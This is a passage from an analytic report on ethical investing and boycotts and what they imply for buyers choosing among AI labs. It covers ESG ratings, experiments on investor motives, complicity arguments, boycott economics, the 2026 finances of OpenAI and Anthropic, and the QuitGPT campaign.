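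Ratings reflected companies' carbon policies and targets more than their actual emissions. Companies with emissions policies and targets had ratings 0.15 to 0.76 points higher on a ten-point scale. Actual emissions had no significant effect on ratings at three agencies. At S&P, a company that halved its emissions could expect to gain about 0.015 points.

Other researchers are less negative about ratings. Heath and colleagues report that their measures of real conduct correlate strongly with ratings, and Hartzmark and Shue found that MSCI's environmental ratings were higher for companies with lower emissions. These findings may be compatible with those of Bams and van der Kroft, who scored companies against others in their industry. Perhaps ratings can distinguish an insurer from a cement maker but are poor at distinguishing a clean cement maker from a dirty one. If so, they are weakest for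 the comparisons a best-in-class investor needs to make, and ratings of AI labs may have the same weakness.

Bams and van der Kroft also cite research that traces the agencies' disagreements to differences in what they include, how they measure it and how much weight they give it. One agency might rank Alder first for its low emissions, while another might prefer Cedar for its detailed climate plan. Heath and colleagues cite evidence that some agencies have retroactively changed their data, which can make old ratings look more accurate than they were.

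Volkswagen is the best-known example of a sustainability ranking choosing the wrong leader. In September 2015, the Dow Jones Sustainability Index named it the leader among car companies. About a week later, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of installing software that turned on full pollution controls only during emissions tests. On the road, some of its diesel cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The index dropped Volkswagen the next month. The company had fooled regulators who tested the cars, so it's not surprising that it also fooled the people who compiled the ranking. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but rewarding companies for the best score does give them a reason to cheat.

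A sector leader can also abandon its commitments, as BP did. In 2020 it said it would cut oil and gas production by 40% by 2030, an unusually ambitious goal for a large oil company. In 2023 it reduced the planned cut to 25%. In 2025, under pressure over its weak share price, it dropped the goal and shifted planned spending from low-carbon energy to oil and gas. An investor who bought BP shares because of the 2020 plan had rewarded the company for cuts it had only promised.

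### The UK label for improvers

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has tried to turn some of these lessons into rules. Since July 2024, funds have been able to use the Sustainability Improvers label for investments that aren't sustainable yet but could become so. According to Powell, at least 70% of the fund's assets must follow its sustainability objective, and the fund must judge those assets against a standard that is "absolute (as opposed to relative)". The fund also needs evidence that the assets can meet the standard over time.

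Under the 15-kilogram standard from the oil example, even Dogwood could qualify if it had a believable plan to meet it. Birch could not qualify because it has no plan, even though it ranks second in the industry.

The fund must also have an escalation plan setting out what it will do if a company falls behind. The FCA's example of bad practice is a fund that keeps talking to a company that isn't improving, without setting a deadline or a next step. An escalation plan would at least have forced BP's owners to decide in 2023 what to do.

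The rules set out what a fund must promise and document, and it's too early to say whether they change how companies behave. The FCA says it hasn't always been clear from applications whether or how funds meet the requirements.

### Funds with a reason to engage

Escalation only works if the fund's managers are willing to put in the effort, which costs them money and mostly benefits other shareholders. Powell describes a 2026 study by Lowry, Wang and Wei, *Are all ESG funds created equal?*, that examines which managers have enough to gain to justify the effort.

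They looked at how much a manager's fees would rise if a company in the portfolio became more valuable. Imagine two funds that both charge 0.8% a year. One owns $50 million of Alder and the other $5 million. If engagement raises Alder's value by 10%, the first manager earns an extra $40,000 a year and the second $4,000, so only the first would earn enough to justify spending much time on Alder.

Lowry and colleagues compared American ESG funds between 2013 and 2020 that held similar shares but had different incentives. Funds with more to gain did more research on environmental and social issues, were less likely to sell after bad news and voted more independently of the firms that advise shareholders. Their analysts were 54% more likely to ask about these issues on a company's earnings call, a chance of about 10% rather than 6.5%.

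Companies seem to have responded. After an outside event in 2016 shifted money between funds, on-site emissions fell significantly at companies that the committed funds favoured, but didn't change significantly at companies that other ESG funds favoured.

This helps explain why Heath and colleagues found so little. In their sample, 81% of funds claimed to engage with companies, and those funds had no more effect than the rest. How much a manager stands to earn from engagement may matter more than what the fund says about it. No label or rating reports a fund's commitment, and Lowry and colleagues had to work it out from each fund's fees and holdings, so someone choosing between two ESG funds can't easily tell which one is committed.

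## Why investors exclude: surveys and experiments on motives

An investor who sells tobacco shares may want fewer people to smoke, or may only want no part in the trade. Economists have run experiments to find out which motive is more common among ethical investors.

### Bidding for a generous company

In *The moral preferences of investors* (Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues, 2025), people bid real money for shares in invented companies. Suppose one earns $1, gives 40 cents to charity and pays the other 60 cents to the shareholder. A selfish person would bid up to 60 cents. So would someone who cares only about results, if the charity gets its 40 cents no matter who owns the share. Someone who likes owning a generous company might bid more.

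Each participant bid for a share in one company that gave to a charity, one that took money from it and one that did neither. A computer then drew a random price, and participants bought at that price if they had bid more, so it made sense to bid what the share was worth to them. The researchers kept only the 832 of 1,047 people who passed a quiz on where the money would go.

For some participants, the charity gained or lost the money whether or not they bought the share. Their bids still rose by 37 cents for each extra dollar the company gave. For the others, the charity gained or lost the money only if they bought the share, and their bids rose by 55 cents per dollar. The difference could be due to chance. Bonnefon and his co-authors conclude that investors want companies that match their values, and they find no evidence that investors invest in order to have an effect.

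The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The gap might be zero, but the margin of error also allows a gap of about 40 cents. In a separate sample with stakes five times as high, the figures were 30 and 56 cents, a difference that could again be due to chance. Roughly combining the two samples gives a gap of about 20 cents, which is borderline statistically significant. So some participants probably cared about what their purchase achieved. But people would still pay more than half as much for generosity when their purchase achieved nothing.

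Most participants could also donate some of their own money at the end, and 24% did. When the company's gift didn't depend on the sale, bidding high could only make money for the experimenters, while donating would have helped the charity.

### Half a ton or five tons

Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022), in *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, varied the size of the effect instead. In 2020 they asked members of a Dutch investors' association to choose between two funds with the same past return and risk. One fund also reduced carbon dioxide emissions through projects the researchers paid for. By varying the funds' fees, they measured how much extra each person would pay on a €1,000 investment. Ten randomly chosen participants received a real investment based on their choices.

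Heeb and his co-authors showed some investors a fund that saved half a ton of carbon dioxide and showed others one that saved five tons. They repeated the test with wealthy people who specialize in impact investing. To check that the method worked, they also ran a version in which the better fund had a higher past return instead of lower emissions.

| Investors | Advantage of the better fund | Extra fee for the small advantage | Extra fee for the large advantage |
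|---|---|---|---|
| 196 private investors | Saves 0.5 or 5 tons | €42.49 | €48.78 |
| 118 impact investors | Saves 0.5 or 5 tons | €48.38 | €49.64 |
| Another group of private investors | Past return higher by 0.5 or 5 percentage points a year | €12.82 | €121.22 |

People would pay over nine times as much for ten times the return, but about the same for ten times the carbon savings. The small differences in the first two rows could be chance. Afterwards, 95% of the private investors could recall the exact saving, so they hadn't overlooked the numbers. On average, these investors guessed that saving a ton costs about €99. By that estimate, the five-ton fund offered almost €500 worth of savings, but they would pay only a tenth of that.

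People who care about results might still behave this way if they set aside a fixed sum for good causes and spend it on whatever is on offer. Heeb and colleagues prefer another explanation, which economists call "warm glow". Participants felt good about choosing the sustainable fund, those who felt better were willing to pay more, and the feeling didn't depend on how many tons of CO2 the fund saved.

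The researchers also showed some investors two green funds side by side. People would pay €40.07 for a fund that saved 5 tons and €31.09 for one that saved 0.5 tons. When the funds saved 0.5 and 0.05 tons, the amounts were €36.89 and €28.01. People would pay about €9 more for the better fund in both cases, and cutting both funds' savings by 90% made no significant difference. The abstract of the 2023 published version also reports that investors respond to relative but not absolute impact.

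This should worry anyone who relies on best-in-class investing to have an effect. If customers pay the same for the best option they see, however good it is, a fund company can earn that fee by offering a weak product next to a weaker one.

The two experiments seem to conflict on whether investors pay more for a larger benefit, because bids in the share auction rose steadily with the amount given to charity. Heeb and his co-authors think the results differ because people can compare a gift in dollars directly with a price in dollars, which is harder to do with tons of carbon. AI buyers don't even have an agreed unit for comparing the safety of two labs.

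### What funds say they are for

In *Decoding Sustainable Investment Strategies*, Yang and Yasuda (2026) used a language model to sort American funds by the purpose each prospectus mentioned most. They labeled 3,575 sentences from fund prospectuses by hand and trained the model on most of them. Financial funds use environmental and social information to raise returns or reduce risk. Moral funds refuse to own certain industries on ethical grounds. Impact funds try to improve what companies do.

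In 2023, they found 1,523 such funds, with $1.7 trillion in assets:

| Stated purpose | Assets in 2023 | Share of assets | Support for environmental and social shareholder proposals, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | $1,470 billion | 88% | 41% |
| Moral | $176 billion | 10% | 47% |
| Impact | $29 billion | 2% | 59% |

Conventional funds supported 25% of these proposals. The language model missed about a third of the impact sentences in a test, so the 2% may be slightly low. But even counting every fund with at least one impact sentence, the total is only $86 billion, or about 5%.

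A prospectus shows how a fund is described, which may differ from why people buy it. A manager with a legal duty to seek good returns has a reason to describe even an ethical exclusion in financial terms. Fund flows offer some indirect evidence of investors' own motives. When performance fell, the flow of money into moral funds dropped by about a third less than the flow into conventional funds, as we would expect if people bought moral funds for what they exclude.

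Impact funds came closest to the strategy that does best in economic models. They invested more than usual in high-emission industries such as utilities, and within those industries they chose firms with lower emissions than their peers. They were also especially likely to support proposals for a company to change its conduct rather than publish a report. After an impact fund invested in a firm, the firm's emissions per dollar of revenue fell relative to those of similar firms. Yang and Yasuda found no such pattern for financial or moral funds.

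The impact funds may not have caused the fall. They look for firms that can improve, so they may just be good at finding firms that were about to. With $29 billion spread over many companies, they rarely own enough of a large utility to tell it what to do. But the study helps explain why Heath and his co-authors found that socially responsible funds had no effect on companies' conduct, since most sustainable funds were not trying to change it.

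### Being an accomplice

AI buyers are customers, who may think differently from shareholders. In *Private sanctions*, Hart, Thesmar and Zingales (2024) asked 3,000 Americans to imagine being a customer, employee or shareholder of a company that stayed in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. 66% said they would leave the company if it cost them nothing, and 43% said they would if it cost them $500.

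The researchers told some people that leaving would hurt the company and others that it would make no difference. This changed the answers of people who imagined being shareholders, but not those of the customers or employees. People who thought leaving would have no effect would still pay about $250 on average to do it. These choices were hypothetical, and hurting the company is not the same as helping Ukraine. Still, the answers suggest that customers who boycott a company mostly want to end their own part in what it does. In the same survey, 61% agreed that doing business in Russia is like being an accomplice in the war.

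Pastor and colleagues describe divestment for such reasons as making the world better for the investors themselves, who no longer have to feel bad about what they own, but not for anyone else. Many people who exclude an industry would reject that description. They think they have a duty not to take part in a wrong, however they feel about it, as the Quakers thought about slaveholding. Their argument has four premises:

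1. The company is doing something seriously wrong.
2. Shareholders knowingly profit from what the company does, and customers knowingly pay for it.
3. A person who knowingly profits from a serious wrong, or pays for it, takes part in it.
4. Taking part in a serious wrong is itself wrong, even if the wrong would continue without that person.

If all four premises are true, it is wrong to own the shares or buy the product without a very good reason. The last premise makes evidence about substitution irrelevant. For example, a dealer who knowingly buys a stolen painting can't excuse the purchase by saying that another dealer would have bought it.

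Philosophers have defended that premise with harder cases. In his 1973 essay *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and do the work faster. Williams thought that any moral theory on which George should obviously accept leaves out the special responsibility each of us has for what we ourselves do. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discussed the 1945 bombing of Dresden. So many planes took part that no single crew made much difference to the firestorm, yet Kutz argues that each airman shares responsibility for what they did together.

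### Tobacco, oil and an AI subscription

The argument is strongest for tobacco. Cigarettes kill many of the people who smoke them as intended, and in 2006 a US federal court found that the largest American makers had deceived the public for decades about the danger. Most smokers start young and many want to stop, which weakens the defense that adults choose to smoke. A shareholder also profits when the company sells more cigarettes, so the second premise is easy to accept.

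An oil major with a good safety record is a harder case. Broccardo and colleagues think that refusing on principle to own a company makes sense for products like tobacco, but less so for carbon emissions, because most investors don't object to companies that emit carbon and just want them to emit less. If investors object to careless drilling that kills workers and spills oil, a company that drills carefully isn't doing what they object to, but its safety record is irrelevant if they object to opening new fields when the world already burns too much oil.

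With an AI subscription, the customer clearly pays the lab, and the dispute is over whether the lab is doing wrong. A critic may say that the lab exposes everyone to a grave danger without their consent. That could be wrong even if no disaster happens, just as drunk driving is wrong even when the driver gets home safely. The lab could reply that the danger is small, or that its rivals would create the same danger anyway, but someone who accepts the fourth premise can't accept the second excuse from the lab any more than from the customer. A lab that says it reduces the overall danger has a better reply, though the customer then needs evidence.

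### Objections and replies

One objection is that an investor or customer is too far removed from the wrong. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree that depends on how serious the wrong is, how much a person contributes to it, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. Buying a secondhand share contributes almost nothing, while a subscription contributes more because it pays the lab directly. But a shareholder comes closer to sharing the company's purpose, since shareholders gain from every sale and a subscriber usually gains nothing when the lab signs up someone else. The Dresden example fits both poorly, since the crews all meant to bomb the city and hardly any subscriber means to put anyone in danger.

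Another objection is that everyone is involved in some wrong. Taxes pay for bad wars, and pension funds own a bit of almost everything. If all this is complicity, the accusation loses most of its force. A partial answer is that some involvement is much easier to avoid. By the earlier estimate, leaving out sin stocks costs about $600 a year on a $1 million portfolio, whereas nobody can easily stop paying taxes. Iris Marion Young gave a different answer in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She argued that people who take part in an unjust system, such as buyers of sweatshop clothes, share a responsibility to work together to change it. On her view, a customer who only cancels hasn't done enough.

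People also do good with the product. A hospital might use an AI model to catch cancers early, and patients would be worse off if it stopped. The complicity argument has to allow for such benefits. Lepora and Goodin discuss aid agencies in refugee camps controlled by perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide, where food for refugees also helped to sustain the killers. They think an agency can be complicit in a wrong and still be right to stay if leaving would be worse. By the same reasoning, a buyer has to justify its complicity, and saving lives can justify much more of it than writing advertisements slightly faster.

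### What complicity means for best-in-class

Best-in-class investing compares companies with one another, but complicity depends on whether a particular company is doing something seriously wrong. If the wrong lies in the product itself, as with tobacco, an investor who picks the best company in the industry still takes part in the trade. If the wrong is a practice that only some companies follow, complicity is a reason to exclude only those companies. An investor could own the others as long as they met a fixed minimum standard, which even the top-ranked company might fail.

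An investor who holds the best firm in a harmful industry usually defends this by its effects, so the finding that most sustainable funds don't change companies seriously weakens that defense. The finding doesn't weaken the case for excluding the industry to avoid complicity, but an investor who does this can't claim to have reduced the harm and has given up the votes that might have reduced it.

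In one situation, investors who exclude a company to avoid complicity could have a better effect than investors who exclude it to reduce harm. In the model by Edmans and his co-authors, a company can't count on an investor who cares only about harm to buy its shares after a cleanup. Investors who only want to avoid complicity will buy the shares for the usual reasons once the company has stopped the practice they object to, like the green investors in the model by Heinkel and his co-authors. This works only if there are enough of these investors and the company can stop doing what they object to, which a cigarette maker can't do without giving up cigarettes.

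## From buying shares to buying services: models of boycotts and the money of AI labs

Most of the research so far is about people who own or finance companies, but an AI buyer is a customer, so the buyer's money goes to the lab rather than to a shareholder selling stock.

Anthropic's plan to list its shares involved both kinds of payment. The company offered about 801 million new shares at an expected price of $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17. Selling these shares would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion for Anthropic before fees. Existing holders offered another 24 million shares, and Anthropic would get nothing from those.

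A commenter in *Ethical AI investments?*, an online discussion, tried to estimate how much a share sale would cost Microsoft. Selling $300,000 of its shares might lower the price by one cent for a month, which might cost the company about $5,000 in extra interest. Every step is a guess, and the real cost could be higher because large technology companies have since started borrowing much more to build data centers. But a customer who cancels a $300,000 contract withholds all of that money, 60 times the estimated cost of the share sale.

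That doesn't make a boycott 60 times as powerful, because the company also saves the cost of serving the customer, and other customers may buy more.

### Why a boycott achieves less than its size suggests

Broccardo and colleagues put divestment and customer boycotts into the same model. All the firms make the same product, and each can stop polluting by paying a fixed cleanup cost. Boycotters buy only from clean firms. The clean product has to sell for exactly the cost of the cleanup more than the dirty one, or firms would have no reason to make it.

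Suppose 100 firms each make one unit a year, and a price cut equal to the cleanup cost would lead customers to buy 50 more units. A tenth of the customers then start a boycott.

| | Before the boycott | During the boycott |
|---|---|---|
| Boycotters buy | 10 dirty units | 5.5 clean units |
| Other customers buy | 90 dirty units | 94.5 dirty units |

The boycotters buy less because the clean product is more expensive. Weaker demand makes the dirty product cheaper, so the other customers buy more of it. A boycott by 10% of customers therefore cleans up only 5.5% of firms. If v is the share of customers who boycott, N the number of firms and D the extra units that customers would buy after such a price cut, the number of clean firms is

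v × N − v × (1 − v) × D.

In the example, this is 10 − 4.5. If customers cared less about price, so that D was 10, about nine firms would clean up. If D was 111 or more, none would.

AI customers seem to care about price. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recent recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts". So if a boycott led a lab to cut prices, other customers would probably use more of its service.

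The same formula applies to divestment, with investors' sensitivity to price in place of customers'. Investors can usually replace one share with another easily, so they may be very sensitive to price. Suppose a discount equal to the cleanup cost would make them want to buy extra shares equal to ten times the number that exist. Then more than 90% of investors would have to divest before any firm cleaned up. Broccardo and colleagues think an activist should try to persuade customers rather than investors when a product is harder to replace than a share.

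The evidence on actual boycotts is mixed. Broccardo and colleagues cite Friedman's study of 90 American boycotts, 24 of which at least partly achieved their aims. Another study found that French wine sales in the United States fell by 26% after France opposed the Iraq war, but a third study disputes this. Broccardo and colleagues also cite King's finding that boycotts succeed mostly by damaging a company's reputation in the media, not by reducing its sales. A public campaign such as the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT could therefore affect the lab more through bad publicity than through lost revenue.

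The model also assumes that firms can't expand and that many of them compete, whereas frontier AI labs are adding capacity quickly and only a few make the most capable models. Broccardo and colleagues expect boycotts to work better against a firm with market power. If enough people refuse to deal with such a firm, it may clean up to win them back, without any loss to them.

### Who would join

The boycotters in the model care about results, so each compares the cost of joining with the harm that joining prevents. In the example above, the model's equations imply that when a tenth of customers are boycotting, one more boycotter bears a cost about a third larger than the cost of the cleanup they bring about, because other customers undo part of the effect. Joining costs less as the boycott grows, but even in the most favorable case a boycotter bears three-quarters of the cleanup cost. A boycott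 can therefore last only if some people care enough to pay most of that cost themselves.

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales use the chemical company DuPont as an example. In 1984, DuPont could have spent $19 million to burn a toxic waste called PFOA instead of releasing it into the Ohio River, where it did about $350 million of harm. If every firm faced the same choice, nobody would boycott unless some customers were willing to give up at least four cents to spare other people a dollar of harm. *Exit vs. Voice*, a short summary of an early version of their paper, reports that people with roughly the level of concern seen in experiments wouldn't boycott unless the pollution was extremely harmful.

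Some people think AI could do far more harm than it would cost to prevent. If a precaution would cost the labs $1 billion and prevent $1 trillion of expected harm, a boycott might hold together even among people who would give up less than a tenth of a cent to prevent each dollar of harm. But the model assumes that everyone agrees on the size of the harm, and AI customers don't. It also leaves out people who boycott to avoid complicity and would do so even if it had no effect.

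Joining a boycott gets cheaper as others join, so the same customers might all boycott or all keep buying, depending on what they expect each other to do. A large, visible buyer can change those expectations. It can also make a believable promise to keep boycotting, which matters because boycotters may be tempted to return to the cheaper product once firms have cleaned up. Broccardo and colleagues give the example of Unilever, which announced in June 2020 that it would stop advertising on Facebook and Twitter for the rest of the year. The public could check whether Unilever had stopped, which is rarely possible with an individual's purchases.

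A boycott can also do more harm than good. In the model, people who care a lot about others sometimes boycott even when the cleanup costs more than the harm it prevents.

### The vote that customers don't have

In the same model, shareholder votes work much better. An investor with a $500,000 portfolio spread across the whole US market would have lost about 19 cents if DuPont had burned its waste. Nearly anyone with a little concern for others would give up 19 cents to prevent hundreds of millions of dollars of harm. If most shareholders care even slightly about others, the firm cleans up whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. The vote also binds shareholders who voted against cleaning up, so nobody can leave the cost to others.

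A large owner has more to lose. The Bronfman family held about 20% of DuPont, so its share of the cost would have been $3.8 million. Broccardo and colleagues use the family only to illustrate the calculation and have no evidence that it took part in the decision.

Customers have no vote, even if many of them are slightly concerned, and a lab can refuse one customer's safety terms without the others finding out.

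Ordinary shareholders may not be much better off. Anthropic plans to give its founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally chooses a majority of the board. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the first version of the filing, that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely. Broccardo and colleagues say that voting can't work where one party has a majority of the votes, citing Mark Zuckerberg's control of Facebook.

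Employees may have more influence than either group. Skilled workers are often harder to replace than customers, so Broccardo and colleagues think a boycott by workers could succeed where one by customers fails.

### Withholding custom and capital together

People are often both customers and investors. Hakenes and Schliephake (2022), in *Responsible Investment and Responsible Consumption*, concluded that such people could reduce a harm most effectively by cutting their spending and investment in proportion.

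Suppose it takes $10 of capital to make one unit of a harmful product, and a group buys 10 units and supplies the $100 needed to make them. If they only stop buying, the price falls and others buy more. If they only withdraw their $100, firms make fewer units, the price rises, and higher profits attract other investors. If they do both, supply and demand each fall by 10 units. Neither the price nor the return to investors changes, so nobody else has a reason to buy or invest more.

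The result doesn't depend on how easily people can replace the product or how much investors dislike risk. *Responsible Investment and Responsible Consumption*, by Hakenes and Schliephake, states in the abstract of its *Management Science* version that neither strategy is efficient on its own. This is good news for a minority of investors who could never win a shareholder vote.

Withholding both purchases and capital is less useful to most AI customers, because they don't finance the labs and so have no capital to withhold. A large company might manage both by canceling its AI contracts and keeping its pension fund out of the labs' share sales. The strategy also requires that the capital be new money for the firm and that people commit to both cuts in advance. It makes the industry smaller without making it safer, so it supports exclusion rather than best-in-class buying.

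### When buying from the leader beats buying nothing

The case for buying from the safest lab must depend on what the purchase changes elsewhere. Let a be the harm each extra dollar of revenue causes at the safest lab (the leader), and b the harm it causes at a less safe lab (the laggard). Let r be the share of withdrawn spending that other customers replace.

A dollar spent at the leader adds only 1 − r dollars to its revenue, so the added harm is a × (1 − r). If a is above zero, buying nothing is better unless the purchase has some other benefit.

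It could have two. The leader might use the money to win customers from the laggard, or the purchase might encourage a lab to reform. For each extra dollar the leader gains, let k be the sales the laggard loses and g the harm that reform prevents. The total effect of the purchase on harm is then

(1 − r) × (a − b × k − g),

and buying from the leader beats buying nothing if

b × k + g > a.

The replacement rate r has dropped out of the comparison. If other customers replace most of what a buyer withdraws, the buyer's choice matters less, but the better option stays the same. That wouldn't hold for effects that don't depend on the lab's revenue, such as publicity.

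The sales in k must come from other customers. A buyer that moves its own contract from the laggard to the leader can't count that contract as a benefit, because buying nothing would also have taken it away from the laggard.

In the invented figures used earlier, each extra $1 million of revenue leads to 2 units of harm at the leader, here called Ginkgo, and 4 at the laggard, Hazel. A buyer has $10 million to spend, but other customers would replace 60% of it, so only $4 million would be extra revenue.

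| What the buyer does | Change in harm, compared with buying nothing |
|---|---|
| Buys from Hazel | +16 units |
| Buys from Ginkgo, with no further effect | +8 units |
| Buys from Ginkgo, which then takes $1 million of sales from Hazel | +4 units |
| Buys from Ginkgo, which then takes $2 million of sales from Hazel | 0 |
| Buys from Ginkgo, which then takes $3 million of sales from Hazel | −4 units |

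At least 50 cents of every extra dollar Ginkgo gains has to come from Hazel. If Ginkgo were only slightly safer, at 3.8 units per $1 million, the minimum would be 95 cents. The case for the leader is therefore weakest for people who think all the labs are about equally dangerous.

Reform can offset the added harm instead. Suppose Hazel has sales of $1 billion a year and causes 4,000 units of harm. A reform that cut this by 5% would prevent 200 units. If the buyer's $10 million contract with Ginkgo made that reform at least four percentage points more likely, it would offset the 8 units of added harm. That may be a lot to expect from one contract worth 1% of Hazel's sales. Twenty such buyers would have more influence, but they would add 160 units of harm, so they would have to make the reform 80 percentage points more likely. As with Cedar, the ideal reward is just large enough to get the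 firm to act.

Buyers can also offer labs a reward for reform by promising to sign a contract once a lab meets a stated standard. An assessment of buying from the leader today should therefore count only the reform that such a promise wouldn't have produced.

It's hard to tell how much business the labs take from one another. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew by almost half between the second and third quarters of 2026, and their combined revenue rose from about $18 billion to $27 billion, though the total is rough because they calculate revenue differently. With so many new customers, one lab can grow without the other shrinking. But each might have grown faster if the other hadn't existed, and k depends on that comparison. A lab that loses business might also respond by cutting prices or rushing out its next model, which could make k smaller or even negative.

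### What pays for frontier AI

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts its operating loss at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before. Customers therefore covered a little less than half of its costs of about $20.9 billion. This adjusted loss leaves out some expenses. One is $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting.

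Investors have to cover most of that gap. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has completed the first $11 billion. That is about as much as its adjusted loss for one quarter, although a company's loss can be larger or smaller than the cash it uses.

Anthropic comes much closer to living on what its customers pay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives these figures from its amended filing:

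| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out share-based pay and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations. On that basis, Anthropic made a profit of about $2.5 billion in the third quarter. The company blames the operating loss mainly on computing capacity rented at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the cost of the short-notice capacity at $5 billion.

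Anthropic also has a lot of money in reserve. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that in the first half of 2026, the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, and it spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-term assets.

An extra million dollars of revenue may therefore do little right away at a lab with $131 billion in reserve. Such a lab can already pay for any training run it has the computers for. Its immediate limit is more likely to be computing capacity, as Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals suggest. If so, a customer who leaves frees up some capacity, and the lab can rent less, serve someone else or use the computers for research. That research could speed up the work that worried the customer. Outsiders can't tell which a lab would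 do.

Some labs depend even less on AI customers. Google DeepMind's parent company earns most of its money from advertising, so the lab could keep developing models even if many AI customers left.

### What losing 1% of customers would do

If 1% of customers left, each paid an average amount, and nobody replaced them, the direct effect would be:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost per quarter | $100 million | $170 million |
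| Revenue lost per year | $400 million | $680 million |
| Quarterly loss as a share of the lab's operating costs | 0.5% | 1.0% |

OpenAI's adjusted loss would grow from $10.9 billion to $11 billion. Anthropic's operating loss would grow proportionally more, from $567 million to $737 million, but the extra $170 million is about 0.1% of the $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit that Nolan reports.

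Even these figures are too high, because a lab spends less when it has fewer customers to serve. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing for $11.6 billion of revenue. If computing costs fell in proportion to revenue, savings would offset almost half of the $170 million. The savings are probably smaller, since some of the computing presumably goes to research, but a lab renting extra capacity can give up the most expensive part first. If other customers replaced half of the lost revenue, the effect would halve again.

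Some customers also matter much more than others. Tully reports that 11,900 businesses each bring Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Losing 119 of the largest, or 1% of the group, would cost Anthropic far more revenue than losing 1% of individual subscribers. But a $1 million contract is only about 0.0015% of the company's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

### How revenue affects the price of new money

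Losing customers also makes raising money more expensive for a lab. Investors value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, about 31 times its annual revenue if the third quarter is typical. If that ratio stayed the same, a 1% fall in revenue would lower the valuation by about $12.5 billion.

If OpenAI sold the same number of shares that brought in $11 billion, it would raise $110 million less. It wouldn't lose $12.5 billion, because it sells only a small part of itself at a time. It could still raise the full $11 billion by selling about 0.889% of the company instead of 0.88%. Its existing owners would then bear the cost, and its budget wouldn't change.

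The effect on Anthropic would be larger because its planned sale is larger. A 1% lower price would cost it about $590 million on 801 million shares, assuming a price in the middle of its range. This one-time loss would be almost as large as the $680 million of revenue lost in a year.

One advantage of a customer boycott over a share boycott is that it leaves no bargain for other investors. When customers leave, expected profits fall, so the shares are worth less to everyone and nobody has a reason to push the price back up.

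Investors might also react more strongly than this calculation assumes, because they are paying mainly for growth. If they saw a 1% loss as the start of a trend, the valuation could fall by much more than 1%. But some evidence suggests they wouldn't overreact. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%, and Mowshowitz writes that early news of the slowdown lowered the company's value in prediction markets by only about 4%. He thinks this was partly because people already knew the company had been through a difficult period.

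Losing customers would matter much more if investors became unwilling to put in new money. OpenAI would have had to cut its costs by more than half to cover them with its third-quarter revenue. Anthropic could manage for longer, but it has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Tully calculates that Anthropic can't cancel contracts worth about $441 billion, which is six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It has to pay for them whether or not it still has the customers to use the capacity.

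## What AI customers and ethical investors did in 2026

In 2026, many customers tried to punish OpenAI. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, and claimed millions of supporters. Later in the year, ethical investors had to decide whether to buy shares in Anthropic. Some thought it was the most responsible AI lab, and others thought it shouldn't be selling shares yet.

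### Leaving one lab for another

QuitGPT grew out of anger about political donations. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, a loose group of activists started it after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports President Trump. The organizers then added OpenAI's deals with federal agencies to their complaints. An unofficial copy of QuitGPT's website also lists objections to the company's lobbying for data centers, its advertising plans and people's emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

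The campaign grew quickly at the end of February, after a dispute over military AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes" or lose its Pentagon contract. Anthropic refused, because those purposes could include mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal, worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal had the same core safeguards that Anthropic had wanted (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*), but many users didn't believe him.

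That weekend, Anthropic's chatbot Claude took first place from ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that people on social media cited both Brockman's donation and the Pentagon deal as reasons to switch.

Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* describes the QuitGPT campaign as "pro-alternatives rather than anti-AI" and reports that organizers directed people to three competitors, including Claude. Boycotters could keep paying for frontier AI, so the campaign wasn't exclusion in the sense investors use. It wasn't quite best-in-class either, because it singled out one company for bad conduct and accepted several others.

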